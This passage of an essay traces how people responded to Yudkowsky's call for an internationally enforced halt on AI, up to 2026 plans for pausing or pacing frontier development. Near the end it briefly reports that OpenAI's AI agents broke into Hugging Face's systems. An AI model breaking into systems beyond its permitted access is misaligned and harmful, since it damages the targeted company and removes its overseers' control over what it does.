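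A German commenter on LessWrong started from the opposite position but reached a similar conclusion. They did not want anyone to bomb data centers in Silicon Valley, China or Russia, and wouldn't ask their government to do what they would refuse to do themselves. But they also thought that without enforcement only the most ethical developers would obey a treaty, while the rest would carry on. They therefore signed none of the letters. They wrote that anyone who did want a working treaty was committed to enforcing it violently if diplomacy failed, so they were "highly sympathetic to Eliezer not mincing words".

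Several firm opponents of a halt agreed with Yudkowsky about what it would involve. Matthew Barnett, who argued in the 2023 debate that an indefinite pause might need a global police state, pointed out that a ban in the United States was not enough if somebody could train the AI in Switzerland. Yudkowsky made the same argument about Iceland but drew the opposite conclusion. Belrose and Barnett expected a serious ban to lead to war or tyranny and saw this as a reason to oppose it, while Yudkowsky supported a ban despite the risk of war. Those who disagreed with both sides about what a halt would involve were mostly people in between, who wanted a pause and expected chip controls and diplomacy to be enough.

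That disagreement is about how governments behave, and a person's view of alignment doesn't settle it. In the debate, Belrose thought most such treaties fail and that one strict enough to work would require some degree of global tyranny. Manheim answered that the bans on human cloning and on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer had worked without tyranny. By the end, Manheim was convinced that most of the participants' differences were about predictions and very few were about values.

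Low estimates of the risk did not always go with opposition either. Bensinger and RobertM had argued that the policy could make sense at 10 or 20 percent, though neither gave such a figure as his own. A LessWrong commenter agreed with most of the op-ed but doubted that alignment was falling as far behind as Yudkowsky claimed, because OpenAI reported that GPT-4 was better aligned than GPT-3. The commenter compared building AGI to boarding a plane. If a flight is worth 10 points and dying in a crash loses 1,000, the flight is worth taking only if the chance of survival is about 99 percent or better. By the same arithmetic, anyone who puts the risk of extinction above about 1 percent should want AI to slow down. This argument supports slowing down but doesn't account for the harm enforcement could do, which was the point in dispute.

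Some people who were frightened of AI disliked the passage. In a comment, the user justsaying, self-described as "genuinely frightened of AGI", supported treaties but rejected bombing China, and later edited the comment to say that bombing the data centers of weaker countries was probably wrong too. Mowshowitz thought the policy followed from Yudkowsky's beliefs but would have cut the two most-quoted sentences. Counts of the op-ed's critics tend not to distinguish between objecting to the wording, as he did, and rejecting the policy.

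Greg_Colbourn, one of the op-ed's warmest supporters, endorsed a milder policy than the one Yudkowsky proposed. He had cried after reading the op-ed and wrote "Shut it all down." But when justsaying objected to bombing China, Greg_Colbourn explained that he had taken a "rogue datacenter" to mean a reckless private group or a terrorist cell, whereas Yudkowsky wrote of a country building the cluster. He hoped the country the group was in would close it down itself. Another user, Jason, replied that any such group would be on some country's territory unless it operated from a ship in international waters, and could hardly build AGI unless that country allowed it.

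Devin Kalish, a mild supporter of the op-ed, raised a better objection than most of its opponents did. He wished critics would focus on what makes an international authority legitimate. He asked whether NATO, if it adopted the treaty, could threaten China without behaving like the mafia, and whether they could all threaten Russia if China then joined. He thought Yudkowsky should have said how many countries, with what share of the world's population, had to agree first.

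People also changed their minds, some within hours. Early on 30 March, jacquesthibs expected the field to lose its credibility because of the op-ed, and thought speeding up alignment research might be a better message than long bans. A day later, Jeff Bezos had started following Yudkowsky on Twitter, and jacquesthibs saw how alignment might attract far more investment. This shift came from new evidence about how powerful people were reacting rather than from a change in strategy.

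### Who is missing from the evidence

The LessWrong threads are a poor guide to the size of each camp, because the moderators had sent arguments about the basics of AI risk elsewhere. They considered even doubts about Yudkowsky's level of confidence "somewhat on the fence", and expected users who raised them to give their own estimate and engage with the common arguments for a higher one.

The rules kept the discussion from starting over every day, but they also made it harder for someone who thought the risk was 1 percent to say so without elaborating. One user worried that others would take any disagreement with Yudkowsky as a sign that the person hadn't read the background material. Opponents of pausing were the most likely to be discouraged.

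The Effective Altruism Forum had no such rule for its thread, and votes there don't show a clear majority for either side. RobertM's defense of the policy scored 24 points, and the titotal comment it answered scored 7. But David Mathers's objection to preemptive strikes scored 40, and Daniel_Eth's reply, which only clarified that Yudkowsky wasn't calling for any strike at present, scored 44. The comment about the four friends scored highest, with 124, and took no side on airstrikes.

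The September debate had named authors and longer arguments, but its organizers invited the writers, and most of them posted one essay and left. Since nobody there would defend what the pause letter requested, a signature on it is weak evidence of which camp a person was in. A friend of Aaronson's in academic AI, a longtime skeptic of AI doom, signed because each new model made everyone's safety papers obsolete before they could publish them. Aaronson concluded, with some irony, that six months might not be enough to save civilization but was just enough to get papers into AI conferences.

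Not everyone who opposed the letter thought alignment was tractable. The computer scientist Henry Kautz commented on Aaronson's post that a government moratorium would never stay limited to six months or to language models. He expected the United States and Europe to lose years of research funding while China moved ahead. His argument was about national competition and did not depend on how hard alignment is.

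### Where the camps had moved by 2026

MIRI's largest change came before the op-ed. In 2021 Yudkowsky had said that Earth would never coordinate well enough to shut down its computing industry, and that "we have a technical problem". About a year before the op-ed, he was still telling people who hoped to solve AI through policy to try the easier task of banning dangerous virus research first. When a LessWrong user later compared these remarks with the op-ed, he replied that he was still not very optimistic about policy, but that "there is just nothing else left". In January 2024 MIRI's chief executive said policy work offered "a glimmer of hope".

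Since then MIRI has kept the use of force in its proposals but added more steps around it. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that governments won't adopt their agreement immediately. They present it as an end goal and include a plan for reaching it in stages. The institute has used milder language for general readers. *The Problem* (Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues, 2025) lists among its key points that a "sufficiently aggressive policy response" can avert catastrophe, without specifying how aggressive. Journalists still remember the original wording. The Decoder's *If anyone builds it, everyone dies, researchers warn* introduced Yudkowsky as someone who had called for military strikes on rogue data centers.

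Support for a halt has spread well beyond MIRI. In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, which had asked for a six-month pause in 2023, began collecting signatures for a prohibition on superintelligence, to last until the public wanted it and scientists broadly agreed that it could be built safely. Andrea Miotti, who runs the London-based campaign group ControlAI, made a similar demand in TIME three and a half years after Yudkowsky's op-ed appeared there. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) urged governments to act "instead of waiting for another warning shot". *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026) reports that people as different as Whoopi Goldberg and Steve Bannon had praised Yudkowsky and Soares's book, and that Representative Brad Sherman had held it up in Congress. People can praise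 the book without supporting its military clause, and calls for a prohibition don't specify how far a government should go against a country that refuses.

The most detailed plan for a slowdown in 2026 came from people who don't fit into one camp. The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040*, published in July, recommends that the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030, when it would otherwise arrive, to 2040. Lawfare notes that the project's director, Daniel Kokotajlo, is a former OpenAI researcher. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Introduction for and Reactions to Plan A*, welcomed the plan as a "positive vision" and named Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety group Redwood Research, as one of the team. In the interview *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, Kokotajlo called the plan the least bad one he knew of.

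*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) explains how the deal is meant to hold without the two countries having to trust each other. They would jointly control the supply of new AI chips, trace the existing ones, and move them all into data centers that each side's auditors can inspect. Other countries would follow the rules in return for access to the AIs and a share of the wealth they produce. The planners estimate that inspectors could find 98.5 percent of existing chips. A government that hid the other 1.5 percent and trained a military AI on them would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage, and by then the deal should have served its purpose.

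Plan A can therefore tolerate a small amount of cheating. Yudkowsky's proposal could not, because he thought an AI trained on a single cluster might kill everyone. Under Plan A's timetable, the two countries raise the ceiling on AI capabilities together, stop at about the level of the best human experts in the mid-2030s, and use those AIs for alignment research in guarded data centers. If Plan A is wrong about how long a hidden project would take, or if alignment takes longer than hoped, a government that discovered hidden chips would again have to choose between an airstrike and the risk of letting the chips run.

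Alexander's own position had changed considerably. In 2023, when he put p(doom) at about 20 percent, he was "willing to consider" a regulatory or surgical pause, but doubted that governments would be willing to enforce a stop by force. By 2026 he was advocating a joint regime with China, though he worried that it might collapse as arms control treaties between the United States and Russia had. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* called the plan essentially an arms control deal, "an old and simple idea".

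People who had rejected a bombing campaign in 2023 could still object to a negotiated slowdown. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?* (2026) approves of two elements of the plan but predicts that an attempt at it would fail by its planners' own standards and destroy things its author personally cares about.

The companies changed their public position most. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that "we must slow the pace" at which companies improve their models' capabilities, so that work on preventing risks could keep up. He had long presented Anthropic as a middle way between recklessness and leaving the technology to authoritarian governments. Karpf (2026) reported in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman and Elon Musk had both responded favorably, but objected that a company winning the race and preparing to sell shares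 should not be trusted to set the race's speed.

Amodei did not propose a halt, and he promised that progress would "still seem fast". *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, published in November, set out principles for legislation and steps Anthropic had taken voluntarily. He also rejected the picture of AI as a roll of "grim cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because he thought the risk depends on how people build the technology. On that view, there is no single p(doom) to weigh against the risk of war. Three years after the op-ed, the head of a leading AI company accepted that AI was advancing too fast, but he still disagreed with Yudkowsky about nearly everything that had led him to call for airstrikes.

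Some people in the field now think a treaty would come too late. In *Orienting to 1 year AGI timelines*, Jurkovic (2026) estimated in November that superintelligence would probably arrive around early 2028 unless somebody slowed it down, and that in many scenarios avoiding catastrophe would require a pause or drastic slowing within six to twelve months. Jurkovic recommended pressing AI companies to do this without government involvement, or lobbying California for a law or executive order. Jurkovic thought lobbying in Washington was worth trying mainly if there was an incident about ten times as severe as the one that July, when OpenAI's AI agents broke into the systems of the company Hugging Face.

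A pause agreed among a few American companies would not need airstrikes, and safety researchers could argue for it without losing the companies' trust. It would not bind anyone in China, so its length would depend on how far behind Chinese developers were. That makes it much closer to the surgical pause debated in 2023 than to the worldwide ban in Yudkowsky's op-ed.
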